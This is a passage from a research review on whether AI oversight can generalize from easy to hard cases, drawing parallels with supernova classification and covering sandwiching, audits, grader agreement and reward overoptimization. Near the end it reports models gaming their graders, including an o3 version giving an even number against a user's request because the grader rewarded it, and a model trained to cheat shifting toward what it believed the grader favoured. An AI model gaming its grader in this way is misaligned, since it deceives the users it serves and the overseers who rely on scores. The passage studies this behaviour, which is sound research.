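$$E \le \varepsilon_2 + a - 2c\,\varepsilon_2\,(1 - b - r).$$

- $\varepsilon_2$ is the supervisor's error rate on hard-only cases.
- $a$ is how often the strong model disagrees with the supervisor on those cases.
- $b$ is how often it disagrees on overlap cases that the supervisor labelled correctly.
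- $r$ is the share of those overlap cases where the strong model's answer changes too easily between similar cases.
- $c$ measures how well the overlap cases connect to the hard-only ones. When it is large, any sizeable group of correctly labelled overlap cases resembles many of the hard-only cases that the supervisor mislabelled.

Suppose the supervisor is wrong about 40% of hard-only cases, $a$ is 30%, and $b$ and $r$ are both 5%. With $c = 0.8$, the strong model's error rate is at most 12%. With $c = 0.3$, the bound is 48%, which guarantees no improvement on the supervisor. The overlap density doesn't appear directly in the formula, and having many overlap cases would not help if they were unlike the hard-only ones.

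Real data do not come with these categories marked, so the researchers estimate them:

1. Measure how confident the supervisor is about each case, and classify the least confident cases as hard-only.
2. Compare the features of each remaining case with those of the hard-only cases.
3. Classify the cases most similar to a hard-only case as overlap cases and the rest as easy-only.

They tested the idea by having a language model of 0.5 billion parameters supervise one of 8 billion on 19 language data sets. The larger model's accuracy generally rose as they increased the share of detected overlap cases in the training set from 0% to 100%. On some data sets, it approached the accuracy of training on true labels. On others, it only matched the supervisor's accuracy or fell below it, which they attribute to too few overlap cases or mistakes in detecting them.

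The procedure counts a case as overlap only if the supervisor is fairly confident about it, so raising the share of overlap cases also removes many doubtful labels. That could account for some of the improvement. An experiment with artificial data gives clearer evidence. Shin and colleagues kept 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only cases in the training set and added overlap cases five at a time. The strong model improved most on the hard-only cases, where the supervisor could only guess.

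Shin and colleagues also propose choosing data sources by their estimated overlap density. This method beat random sampling on some data sets, although they had built the competing sources with the same detection procedure. An overseer could similarly collect cases that people can judge and that also contain features of the cases they can't. Boone's advice to take spectra of supernovae at intermediate distances follows similar reasoning. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that real data probably contain many levels of difficulty, not two.

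### Training on one level of difficulty at a time

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* divides difficulty much more finely. The researchers collected existing test results for six sets of questions, each of which between 4,354 and 5,870 language models had answered. They estimated difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In the version they used, the probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

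$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}},$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ the question's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 73% chance on one that is a unit easier. Fitting the formula to all the answers gives every question a difficulty without asking any person.

The researchers sorted each set of questions into ten equal bins by difficulty. They fine-tuned a model on one bin, tested it on the other nine, and repeated this for every bin. They used seven models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, all already trained to follow instructions. They reported results as changes from each model's zero-shot accuracy, meaning its accuracy before this fine-tuning.

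Most of the gains were in bins close to the training bin. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, training on the easiest bin helped with other easy questions, but performance dropped sharply from about the middle of the difficulty range. When the gap in difficulty was large, fine-tuning could make a model worse. Training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones. The pattern varied between data sets, and there were almost no gains in any bin on ARC, a set of school science questions.

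Differences in how the two studies measure success may explain why this result seems to contradict Hase and colleagues, who found that easy labels recovered 70% to 100% of the benefit of hard ones. If a model answers 60% of hard questions correctly without training, 62% after training on hard labels and 61.5% after training on easy ones, the easy labels recover 75% of the gap but raise accuracy by only 1.5 points. Gains are likely to be small when a model has already been trained to follow instructions, whereas Hase and colleagues mainly used one without that training. The newer study also can't show exactly what hard labels would have achieved, because it leaves out results for the training bin, where the training and test questions would be the same. Still, a drop below the zero-shot score is a failure by either measure.

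Fine-tuning on such narrow bins may have caused some of the harm. The researchers adjusted all of a model's parameters over five passes through the data, and a bin contained only 76 questions in the smallest data set and 117 in ARC. They excluded two other data sets from their main results because models learned little from bins of fewer than 55 questions. But small bins can't be the whole explanation, because the MMLU-Pro bins had about 1,200 questions each.

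The study does not retest Sun and colleagues' main findings. Its MATH questions are all level 5, so even the easiest MATH bin contains problems that Sun and colleagues counted as hard. It also trained models to answer questions, while Sun and colleagues got their most encouraging results by training graders. It used only plain supervised fine-tuning, the one training method that failed to improve performance on harder instances in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*.

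The effect of the difficulty gap seems real, because *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) found a similar pattern with a different baseline and partly with human measures of difficulty. For competition mathematics, it estimated difficulty from the percentage of students who solved each problem. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on one of seven difficulty bins at a time and compared it with a copy trained on the same number of randomly chosen problems. Training helped most when the training and test problems were similarly difficult. For chess puzzles, they used small models trained on chess games, and the benefit extended across a wider difficulty gap. Even Hase and colleagues found that easy labels helped less when the gap was wide, so the studies disagree mainly about how quickly the benefit shrinks as the gap grows.

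### Whether difficulty is a single scale

For supernovae, the labelled and target sets differ mostly in distance. Autenrieth and colleagues compared the average of each of their 102 features in the two sets. The averages differed by 1.7 standard deviations for brightness and 1.1 for redshift, but by only about 0.09 for a typical other feature. Brightness and redshift both depend on distance, so astronomers know where labels are missing and which additional objects would fill the gap.

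The formula behind the ten bins assumes that questions also differ along a single scale. The researchers tested whether this scale was stable and found that using only a quarter of the models gave almost exactly the same ranking. But a stable ranking can still average over several kinds of difficulty. Two questions can have the same score even though most models fail one for lack of knowledge and the other for lack of careful reasoning, and training on the first may not help models answer the second.

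*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) instead rates each task on 19 separate demands, such as knowledge of natural science, mostly on a scale from 0 to 5. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time when the task's other demands are lower. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, scored 4.3 for natural science.

Overlap is harder to achieve when there are many scales. Suppose 90% of the target questions fall within the range of the labelled questions on each of 19 scales. If the demands were independent, only $0.9^{19}$, or 14%, of the target questions would be within range on all of them. Real demands tend to rise together, so the true share would be higher, but a labelled set can look adequate on every scale and still miss most combinations of demands.

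Generalization from easy cases to hard ones is easier when difficulty varies along something close to a single scale. In the study of procedures, the researchers measured complexity by counting the nodes and connections in the graph behind each problem, so harder instances were larger versions of the same task.

#### Questions that are hard for people and questions that are hard for models

The most important distinction for oversight is between what is hard for people and what is hard for models. People can label questions that are easy for them, but different questions may be hard for a model.

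*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* found that most human measures of difficulty had little correlation with its difficulty scores. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length in MATH, but in MMLU-Pro the correlation for answer length was −0.28. One of the hardest ARC questions for models was a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. One of the easiest questions in a graduate-level set was about a specialised method of depositing thin films, and its correct option largely restated the method's name.

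The correlations may understate the agreement. Question length and answer length are crude measures of what people find hard, and restricting MATH to level 5 problems removes most of its variation in difficulty. *Easy2Hard-Bench* reports that its model-based rankings agreed well with people's judgments about which of two problems was harder, especially for arithmetic word problems. However, its developers selected the models whose rankings best matched people's.

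Other studies find partial agreement between people and models. *HUME* (2025) found an average correlation of 0.52 between human and model performance across 19 combinations of task and language. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports that larger models tended to rank sentence structures by difficulty more as people do, with a correlation of 0.93 for o4-mini, but it compared only seven structures. Both studies averaged over many items, which can hide disagreements about individual ones. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' scores on word puzzles had an average correlation of 0.46 with each other and correlations of 0.28 to 0.42 with human difficulty, although it measured the two kinds of correlation in slightly different ways.

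Recent models still fail some tasks that people find easy and solve some that people find hard. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on tasks that people find easy. The five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated attempts and close variants. The researchers built the tasks from ones that some model had failed, so these figures don't describe easy tasks in general. In the Dutch word puzzles of *The Shared Word* (2026), models generally did better on items that more people solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items on which all three human judgments were wrong.

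A model's accuracy can depend more on its familiarity with the topic than on the level of the question. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared five French speakers with a range of models on trivia. On topics unfamiliar to the models, people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models scored close to chance at every level. Easy questions about one topic would therefore be poor preparation for hard questions about another.

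Developers also can't rely on models to sort questions by human difficulty. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models how hard questions would be for students. The models' estimates tended to match each other rather than the students' results, and larger models were not reliably better. Telling a model to answer like a weaker student did not solve the problem.

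This mismatch may help explain why easy labels worked so well for Hase and colleagues. Questions that are easy for people can include many that are hard for models, so they may cover much of the range of difficulty for a model. Developers could look for questions that people can judge but that place heavy demands on a model, such as long routine calculations or obscure facts with a reliable source. These would not cover combinations of demands that occur only in questions nobody can judge.

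## How anyone can tell that a remedy has worked

Most of the results so far come from experiments in which somebody already knew the answers for the hard cases. The organisers of the supernova challenges could score each program on the faint objects because they had simulated every object, but an astronomer working with real faint supernovae has no correct labels to check a program against.

Testing on labelled objects held back from training is a poor substitute. Revsbech and colleagues trained one classifier on the biased confirmed set from the 2010 challenge and another on 1,200 supernovae drawn at random. They used the challenge's figure of merit to score each classifier on its own labelled set and then on the remaining supernovae. On the labelled set, they classified each supernova using only the trees that had not trained on it.

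| Training set | Figure of merit, labelled | Figure of merit, remaining | Purity, labelled | Purity, remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 0.88 | 0.27 | 97% | 57% |
| Random | 0.60 | 0.59 | 88% | 87% |

The biased training set scores less than half as well as the random one on unlabelled supernovae, even though it looks much better when judged only on labelled ones.

### Answer keys in the design of a method

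Researchers sometimes use the true labels to design a method as well as to score it. To build STACCATO's training sets, Revsbech and colleagues compared many mixtures of real and synthetic light curves for each of five groups of supernovae. For each group, they looked up the true types of 1,500 unconfirmed supernovae and chose the mixture that gave the best results on them. They scored the chosen mixtures on other supernovae, so the reported AUC is not inflated by testing on the same objects. But the tuning used 7,500 labels in total. A random training set, which they used for comparison, needed only 1,200 labels and gave a higher AUC, so an astronomer who had the 7,500 labels would do better to train on them directly.

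Autenrieth and colleagues object that such labels are unavailable in practice. Revsbech and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest tuning on simulations instead. They also found that generating up to ten synthetic curves from each supernova in the three faintest groups almost always helped. A fixed rule might therefore make tuning unnecessary, but the evidence for that rule also comes from labels that are unavailable in practice.

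The AI experiments have the same limitation, because Hase et al. and Burns et al. relied on true labels that an overseer would lack.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed an experiment, called "sandwiching", that comes closer to the overseer's position. It uses a model that is more capable than one group of people at some task and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model without the experts' help. The experts then grade the result, and their judgment serves as the ground truth.

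*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the full design as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work on the model until they are convinced that it performs well. In the outer loop, the experts check whether the non-experts were right, and the researchers revise the method and try again. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt, because a real overseer would not have an outer loop.

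Their own experiment was simpler and used existing answer keys in place of experts. People answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter assistant that often made mistakes. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
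|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either did alone, but they could not reliably tell which of their answers were correct. The group vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were correct. Bowman and colleagues list as a limitation that participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they did not face the overseer's hardest task, deciding without an answer key whether a method works. They also dropped two of the ten participants, who had beaten the model without its help, and acknowledge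 that this makes it harder to observe cases where the model's help fails.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a similar method on questions chosen to be difficult without specialist knowledge. The questions covered law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 people answered four questions with an assistant whose initial answer was right on exactly three. The participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the assistant. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted its initial answer.

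Half the participants first read the assistant's arguments for both possible answers. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. But they did clearly better than the others on questions the assistant had got wrong. In a second study, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the earlier data and found that participants were less likely to answer exam questions correctly when their conversation with the model went beyond one exchange. Part of the original success could have come from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer on the rest. This strategy works only while people know things that the model does not. A sandwiching experiment should therefore compare its method with simply trusting the model,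 and check whether any advantage remains on questions where people have no knowledge of their own.

Newer experiments extend the design to longer tasks. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts guide a model as it writes software requirements, although they cannot fully specify what they want or reliably check the result. The measure of success is how close they come to what expert supervision would achieve.

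### Whether expert-graded cases can stand in for the rest

Sandwiching requires experts who can grade the work, so it cannot directly test a method on cases that no expert can grade. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that this difficulty is inherent in scalable oversight.

Cotra is fairly hopeful that the results will extend to models that outperform experts. If similar tools work in several fields, and for people at several levels of ability, Cotra sees no particular reason for them to fail when a model goes from slightly worse than the best experts to slightly better. The argument is weaker for models far more capable than the experts. Cotra expects such systems could eventually compromise the cameras and sensors people use to measure outcomes, which would make even the results of an action hard to judge.

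Commenters on the proposal raised other doubts. One compared the non-experts to a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. Although businesses have faced this problem for centuries, the commenter would still expect an owner who knows the law to get a much better contract than one who doesn't. Another pointed out that people largely agree on what good medical advice is but not on what an AI system ought to value, so there may be no accepted experts to grade answers to some questions.

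Going from gradable to ungradable cases is itself a form of easy-to-hard generalization, and researchers can test part of it by running the same method with increasingly wide gaps in expertise between the non-experts and the experts. If assisted non-experts get 95% as many answers right as experts across a small gap, 85% across a medium one and 70% across a large one, researchers shouldn't expect the method to work on questions the experts can't answer. If the percentage stayed level as the gap widened, that would be encouraging, though the method could still fail beyond the limits of the experts' knowledge. Townsend and colleagues ran a similar check in astronomy when they tested on the faintest labelled supernovae.

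Researchers can't yet judge a remedy by how it performs in real use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Other checks apply directly to the target set and need no labels from it. Ordinary cross-validation splits the labelled set into parts, often ten, and tests on each part a model trained on the others. The importance-weighted version multiplies each error by the case's importance weight:

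$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{i=1}^{n_S} w(x_i)\,\ell\big(f_{-i}(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $f_{-i}$ is the model trained without the part that contains case $i$. Under covariate shift and overlap, with correct weights, this is an almost unbiased estimate of the average loss on the target set. Someone can therefore use it both to estimate a model's performance and to choose between models.

Using weighted loss to choose between models worked poorly for Autenrieth and colleagues. When they used it to pick a random forest's settings on the reissued supernova data, two of three ways of estimating the weights gave slightly worse results than using no weights, and the third raised the AUC only from 0.902 to 0.906. In their galaxy experiment, they blended two redshift estimators in the proportions that gave the lowest weighted loss. When the data included 50 columns of random numbers, one of the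 blends did worse than one of its two estimators alone. The method could have selected that estimator alone, so minimizing the weighted loss had led to the wrong choice.

An unbiased estimate is correct on average over many possible labelled sets, but an astronomer has only one. In the supernova data, the 24 labelled objects from the last three strata would carry most of the weight, so the estimate depends mainly on which objects those happen to be. The estimate leaves out any kind of target case that has no labels. The method assumes that the same rule assigns labels in the labelled and target sets, so it cannot detect concept shift.

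### Balance tests within strata

Another check is to compare labelled and unlabelled cases within each stratum, which should look alike if stratification has worked. For the 102 features Autenrieth and colleagues used, the labelled and unlabelled averages differed by a mean of 0.114 standard deviations across the whole supernova data set. Stratification reduced this difference to 0.034 in the first stratum but only to 0.103 in the second.

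Some features matter much more than others for telling supernovae apart, so the researchers also compared the classifier's predictions. A prediction depends only on the features, so if they have the same distribution in both sets within a stratum, the classifier should label about the same share of each set as Type Ia. The table compares StratLearn, which used all 102 features to form its strata, with STACCATO, which used only redshift and brightness. The last column shows the true share, which a real user would not know.

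| Method and stratum | Predicted Type Ia, labelled set | Predicted Type Ia, target set | True Type Ia, target set |
|---|---|---|---|
| StratLearn, 1 | 54% | 56% | 54% |
| StratLearn, 2 | 23% | 25% | 22% |
| STACCATO, 1 | 45% | 33% | 34% |
| STACCATO, 2 | 82% | 53% | 24% |

StratLearn's small differences could easily be due to chance, but differences as large as STACCATO's would arise by chance less than once in a billion times. The test therefore identified the better method without using target labels. It also clearly flagged a problem in STACCATO's second stratum, where the share classified as Type Ia was more than twice the true share.

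A failed test does not always mean bad predictions. In STACCATO's first stratum, the labelled and target sets did differ, but the predicted share for the target set was almost exactly right. On the original 2010 data, StratLearn's differences were statistically significant in both strata, yet it did almost as well as training on a representative set. Autenrieth and colleagues recommend the test mainly for comparing ways of forming the strata.

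Passing the test does not guarantee that a remedy has worked either. A program that labelled a random 54% of each set as Type Ia would pass in the first stratum and be wrong about half the time. Feature alignment makes such a match more likely whether or not the predictions are right. The test also does not detect concept shift, so it would not reveal the bias that Hartley and colleagues found among galaxies of the same colour and brightness. And it needs enough labelled cases in each stratum, which StratLearn's last three strata lacked.

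### Random audits

An audit avoids these assumptions by getting trustworthy labels for a random sample of the target set. If a model's error rate is $p$, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ random checks is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ checks without an error, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 trustworthy labels, and below 0.1% about 3,000. If the auditor finds one error, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, so a 1% bound takes about 470 checks.

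Even a good model will often fail such an audit. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing 300 checks without an error. The bound also applies to the average error rate across the target set. If a particular kind of question makes up 1% of the set, 300 random checks will include about three of them and give little evidence of how well the model answers that kind.

Telescope time limits how many supernovae can be audited. Richards and colleagues' deepest follow-up plan covered 165 randomly chosen supernovae in 400 hours, so 300 would take about 730 hours, and the sample would still exclude anything fainter than magnitude 25. A smaller audit is still useful because supernova classifiers make enough errors to measure with fewer labels. If the true error rate were 20%, an audit of 165 supernovae would estimate it with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

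For AI systems, the obstacle is the quality of the labels. An expert who wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers will report about 15 errors in 300 checks of a perfect model, far too many to support a 1% bound. If the expert notices only a random half of the real errors, the bound doubles to 2%. If the expert shares the model's misconceptions, the audit gives no bound on the errors those misconceptions cause.

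If the expert finds 270 of the 300 sampled answers correct but cannot settle the other 30, the error rate in the sample could be anywhere from zero to 10%. Dropping those 30 would bring back the selection bias that the random sample was meant to avoid.

### Estimating accuracy without full answers

When no expert can supply the correct answer, an expert may still be able to rule out a wrong one. A heart specialist, for example, may not know what disease a patient has but be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses these judgments, called "complementary labels", to estimate a model's accuracy on tasks beyond any single expert.

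In the simplest case, each question has $K$ possible answers and an expert rules out one of the $K-1$ wrong ones at random. If the model chooses the ruled-out answer in a share $q$ of cases, its accuracy is

$$A = 1 - (K-1)\,q.$$

With four possible answers and $q = 10\%$, the accuracy is 70%. Each complementary label carries less information than a full answer, so an equally precise estimate takes about four times as many labels in this example. The paper also combines a few full answers with many complementary labels, and uses the estimates to improve AI systems automatically.

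The formula fails if experts do not choose at random which wrong answers to rule out. If they rule out only absurd answers, which the model never gives, then $q$ is zero and the estimated accuracy is 100%, however often the model chooses a plausible wrong answer.

A language model could also do the judging. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* warns that a judge that is not robustly aligned may have hidden biases, or that a more powerful model may exploit it. Using several judges seems safer, and their agreement can even provide an estimate of their accuracy. If three graders give yes-or-no verdicts and make errors independently, and $g_{ij}$ is how often graders $i$ and $j$ agree, the accuracy $A_1$ of the first grader satisfies

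$$(2A_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2g_{12}-1)(2g_{13}-1)}{2g_{23}-1}.$$

If every pair agrees 82% of the time and the graders do better than chance, each is right 90% of the time.

This method fails when graders share errors, and the agreement rates don't reveal the failure. Suppose 20% of the cases involve a misconception that all three graders hold, so each is wrong on 90% of those cases and right on 90% of the others. Every pair still agrees 82% of the time, and the formula still gives an accuracy of 90%, but the true accuracy is 74%. Canavan and colleagues warn of similar silent failures in methods that train without labels. Adding graders with the same misconception would not help, but checking one grader's verdicts against trustworthy labels would. In a random sample of 50 verdicts, the check would find about 13 errors, while the formula predicts five.

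## Whether errors average out or get exploited

How much a known error rate matters depends on what the labels are for. Cosmologists need only the average distance of Type Ia supernovae at each redshift, and they can get that right from thousands of objects even if some of the labels are wrong. In AI oversight, a single wrong label can matter, and training can push a model towards the answers its grader gets wrong.

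### How BEAMS uses uncertain labels

The simplest way to use a classifier is to keep every supernova above some probability of being Type Ia and treat the sample as pure. This biases the result, because the other types that slip through are mostly fainter and therefore look farther away. Kunz, Bassett and Hlozek (2007), in *Bayesian Estimation Applied to Multiple Species*, proposed a method, known as BEAMS, that keeps every object and puts its probability into the cosmological fit. The likelihood of the cosmological parameters $\theta$ is

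$$L(\theta) = \prod_j \big[P_j\,A_j(\theta) + (1-P_j)\,B_j(\theta)\big],$$

where $P_j$ is the probability that supernova $j$ is a Type Ia. $A_j$ is the chance of its measured distance if it is one, given by a narrow normal distribution around the distance that $\theta$ predicts. $B_j$ is the same for the other types. It uses a wider normal distribution, whose centre and width the fit estimates from the data. In principle the fit has to add up every possible assignment of types, which is $2^N$ terms for $N$ supernovae. If the supernovae are independent, the sum simplifies to this product.

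The measured distance is also evidence about the type, so each object ends up with a revised probability:

$$P'_j = \frac{P_j A_j}{P_j A_j + (1-P_j)B_j}.$$

Suppose that Type Ia distances scatter by 0.1 magnitudes around the prediction, while other types average 2 magnitudes fainter and scatter by 2. If the classifier gives a supernova a 90% probability of being Type Ia, that probability rises to 99.4% when the supernova is 0.1 magnitudes fainter than predicted. When it is 0.5 magnitudes fainter, the probability falls below 0.1% and the supernova hardly affects the fit. Contaminants close to the prediction keep their weight but do little harm to the fit.

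Kunz and colleagues tested BEAMS on two populations like these, with 10 confirmed objects and 1,000 unconfirmed ones, about a third of which were not Type Ia. A plain average would have been wrong by about 0.66 magnitudes. BEAMS gave −0.003 ± 0.004, and the true value was 0. The 10 confirmed objects alone would have given an uncertainty of about 0.03. $N$ objects with an average probability of $\langle P\rangle$ give as much information as $N\langle P\rangle$ confirmed ones. *Photometric Supernova Cosmology with BEAMS and SDSS-II* (2011) reports that, on real data from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, 792 supernovae gave constraints three times tighter than the 297 confirmed ones did.

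All this assumes that the classifier's probabilities are sound.

### The Dark Energy Survey

In *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program*, Vincenzi, Sullivan and colleagues (2021) measured how imperfect labels affect estimates of $w$, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density, which is −1 if dark energy is a cosmological constant. Their classifier, the neural network SuperNNova, needs more than 100,000 light curves for training. All the surveys of the previous 15 years had confirmed only about 10,000 supernovae, mostly bright ones, so the researchers trained it on simulations.

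Nobody knows exactly how the other types of supernova vary. The researchers therefore built five simulations with different assumptions, generated 50 surveys from each, and tested classifiers on simulations they had not trained on. Between 0.8% and 3.5% of the objects classified as Type Ia were something else, and the classifiers found 97.7% to 99.5% of the actual Type Ia supernovae. The table shows the resulting error in $w$ for the main version of the classifier.

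| Method | Error in $w$ across the simulations |
|---|---|
| Treat every object as Type Ia | −0.025 to −0.082 |
| Treat every object as Type Ia, after removing outliers | −0.010 to −0.030 |
| Classifier with BEAMS | +0.002 to +0.008 |

The expected statistical uncertainty was 0.039, so the remaining contamination hardly mattered. Other versions of the classifier gave errors of up to 0.015.

The −0.030 error in $w$ came from a simulation with about as many contaminants as the others. It arose because the contaminants' distances changed with redshift in a way that resembled a different $w$. A distance error of the same size at every redshift would not have biased $w$, because the fit also adjusts the overall brightness of Type Ia supernovae.

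On the real data, the researchers could only compare versions of the classifier. Two alternative training simulations changed $w$ by 0.006 and 0.010. A version that kept information about how bright each supernova was relative to the others changed it by 0.025. They set this version aside because it rejected too many faint Type Ia supernovae. It had probably learned that the other types are usually fainter.

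The survey's main results followed in Abbott, Acevedo and colleagues (2024), *The Dark Energy Survey*. The sample had 1,635 supernovae, of which an estimated 6.5% were not Type Ia. The team enlarged each supernova's distance uncertainty in proportion to $1/\sqrt{P'_j}$, which gave likely contaminants little weight without a probability threshold. Combined with nearby supernovae and other kinds of cosmological data, the sample gave $w = -0.941 \pm 0.026$.

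Two papers give different estimates of how much classification contributed to the systematic uncertainty, probably because they divided by different totals. Vincenzi, Brout and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program*, put it at less than 10%, and Mitra and colleagues put it at about a third. With supernovae alone, the entries for contamination add up to 0.028 in $w$, which is 9% of the sum of all the entries but 37% of the total systematic uncertainty of 0.076. The total is smaller than the sum because some effects partly cancel. The statistical uncertainty was larger than the total systematic uncertainty, at 0.132.

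Other mistakes mattered more. *Supernovae Unite* (2026) describes two errors in the 2024 analysis, one in the formula for how dust reddens light and one in the weights for calibration uncertainty. The dust error shifted the estimated density of matter by one standard deviation. The corrected and recalibrated analysis, *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program* (2025), found a lower matter density with 10% less uncertainty.

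How well an analysis tolerates wrong labels also depends on its statistical model. In *Modeling the probability distribution for cosmological analysis with photometrically classified samples*, Freaza and Reis (2026) refitted the corrected data with two classifiers and three probability thresholds. With a BEAMS-type likelihood, the estimated matter density stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. With their simpler model, which shifts a single normal distribution according to each object's probability, it ranged from 0.25 to 0.44 on the same distances. A standard statistical comparison nevertheless strongly favoured the simpler model. Their analysis leaves out systematic errors.

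Larger samples will make the remaining bias more important, because more data reduce random error but not consistent bias. Vincenzi, Sullivan and colleagues expect the Rubin Observatory's survey to provide at least 25 times as many useful supernovae. If the statistical uncertainty shrank with the square root of the sample size, it would fall from 0.039 to about 0.008, as large as the worst error in the table's last row.

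### Failures that do not average out

An astronomer can give a doubtful supernova a tenth of the usual weight, but an overseer deciding whether an AI system may run a command must either allow it or block it. If a grader misses 2% of dangerous commands and a model issues 100 of them, the chance that at least one gets through is 87%. The harm depends on what that command does, so the grader's average accuracy is a poor guide to it.

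SuperNNova's classifications also do not change the supernovae, so its error rate stays the same as astronomers use it. Training a model against a grader, however, changes the answers that the grader scores.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a flaw that makes the grader give it the top score. In a random sample, this error barely affects the average score. But if a developer generates 1,000 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score, the chosen answer will have the flaw about 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can raise this rate further, because it trains the model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

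### Reward overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to carefully measure this effect, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its preferences as the truth and trained smaller reward models on them, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers against a smaller reward model and tracked the scores from both reward models.

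The smaller model's score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. The researchers measured the amount of optimization by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model's answers and the original's. For choosing the best of $n$ answers, and for reinforcement learning, the true score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

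Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ describes how quickly the grader's errors reduce it. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more training comparisons also led to better true scores.

Random errors alone cannot explain the fall. If a grader's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high score still raises the true quality, though by less than it raises the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the range of the grader's training data. For example, a grader trained on examples where longer answers were better might keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

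Later work confirms the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth and up to 300,000 comparisons. They also proved, for a simplified model, that the true gain cannot exceed

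$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread in the quality of answers, $K$ the KL divergence allowed, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. A law of this form fitted their experiments closely. Because of the logarithm, 100 times as many comparisons raise the limit by only about a quarter when $M$ starts at 3,000 and $p$ is 1.

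In these experiments, optimization found the grader's errors by trial and error. Gao and colleagues, whose models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, warned that their laws might break down once models could. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 increasingly sided with the grader, which suggests that newer models are closer to that point. When the grader was not involved, the effect of the models' beliefs about what users or developers wanted grew little, if at all. In tests designed to reveal siding with the grader, two of the versions reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a clear example, the user asked for an odd number, but the model could see that the grader rewarded even numbers and gave an even one.

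Training a model to cheat on tests made its behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader. Changing what an ordinary copy of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b believed about the grader shifted its behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points toward what it believed the grader favoured. For a copy trained to cheat, the average shift was 86 points.

### A grader trained on easy tasks

Graders usually end up scoring answers unlike those they were trained on because optimization changes the answers. A reward model trained on easy problems and then applied to hard ones, like the one Sun and colleagues used in reinforcement learning, scores such answers from the start. Suppose the solutions to its easy training problems cite a theorem only where it applies. The reward model may learn to give higher scores to solutions that cite theorems. Training on hard problems would then reward citing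 theorems whether or not they apply.

Without labels for hard problems, the developer would also not see the damage, because they would see only the grader's score, which keeps going up. Gao and colleagues could plot the true score because they had a stand-in for the truth.

Stopping optimization at the point that works best on easy problems can still make answers to hard problems worse. In the best-of-$n$ formula, the true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ is the same on hard problems but $\beta$ is twice as large, stopping at the peak for easy problems gives no gain on hard ones. If $\beta$ is more than twice as large, the optimized answers to hard problems are worse than the original ones.

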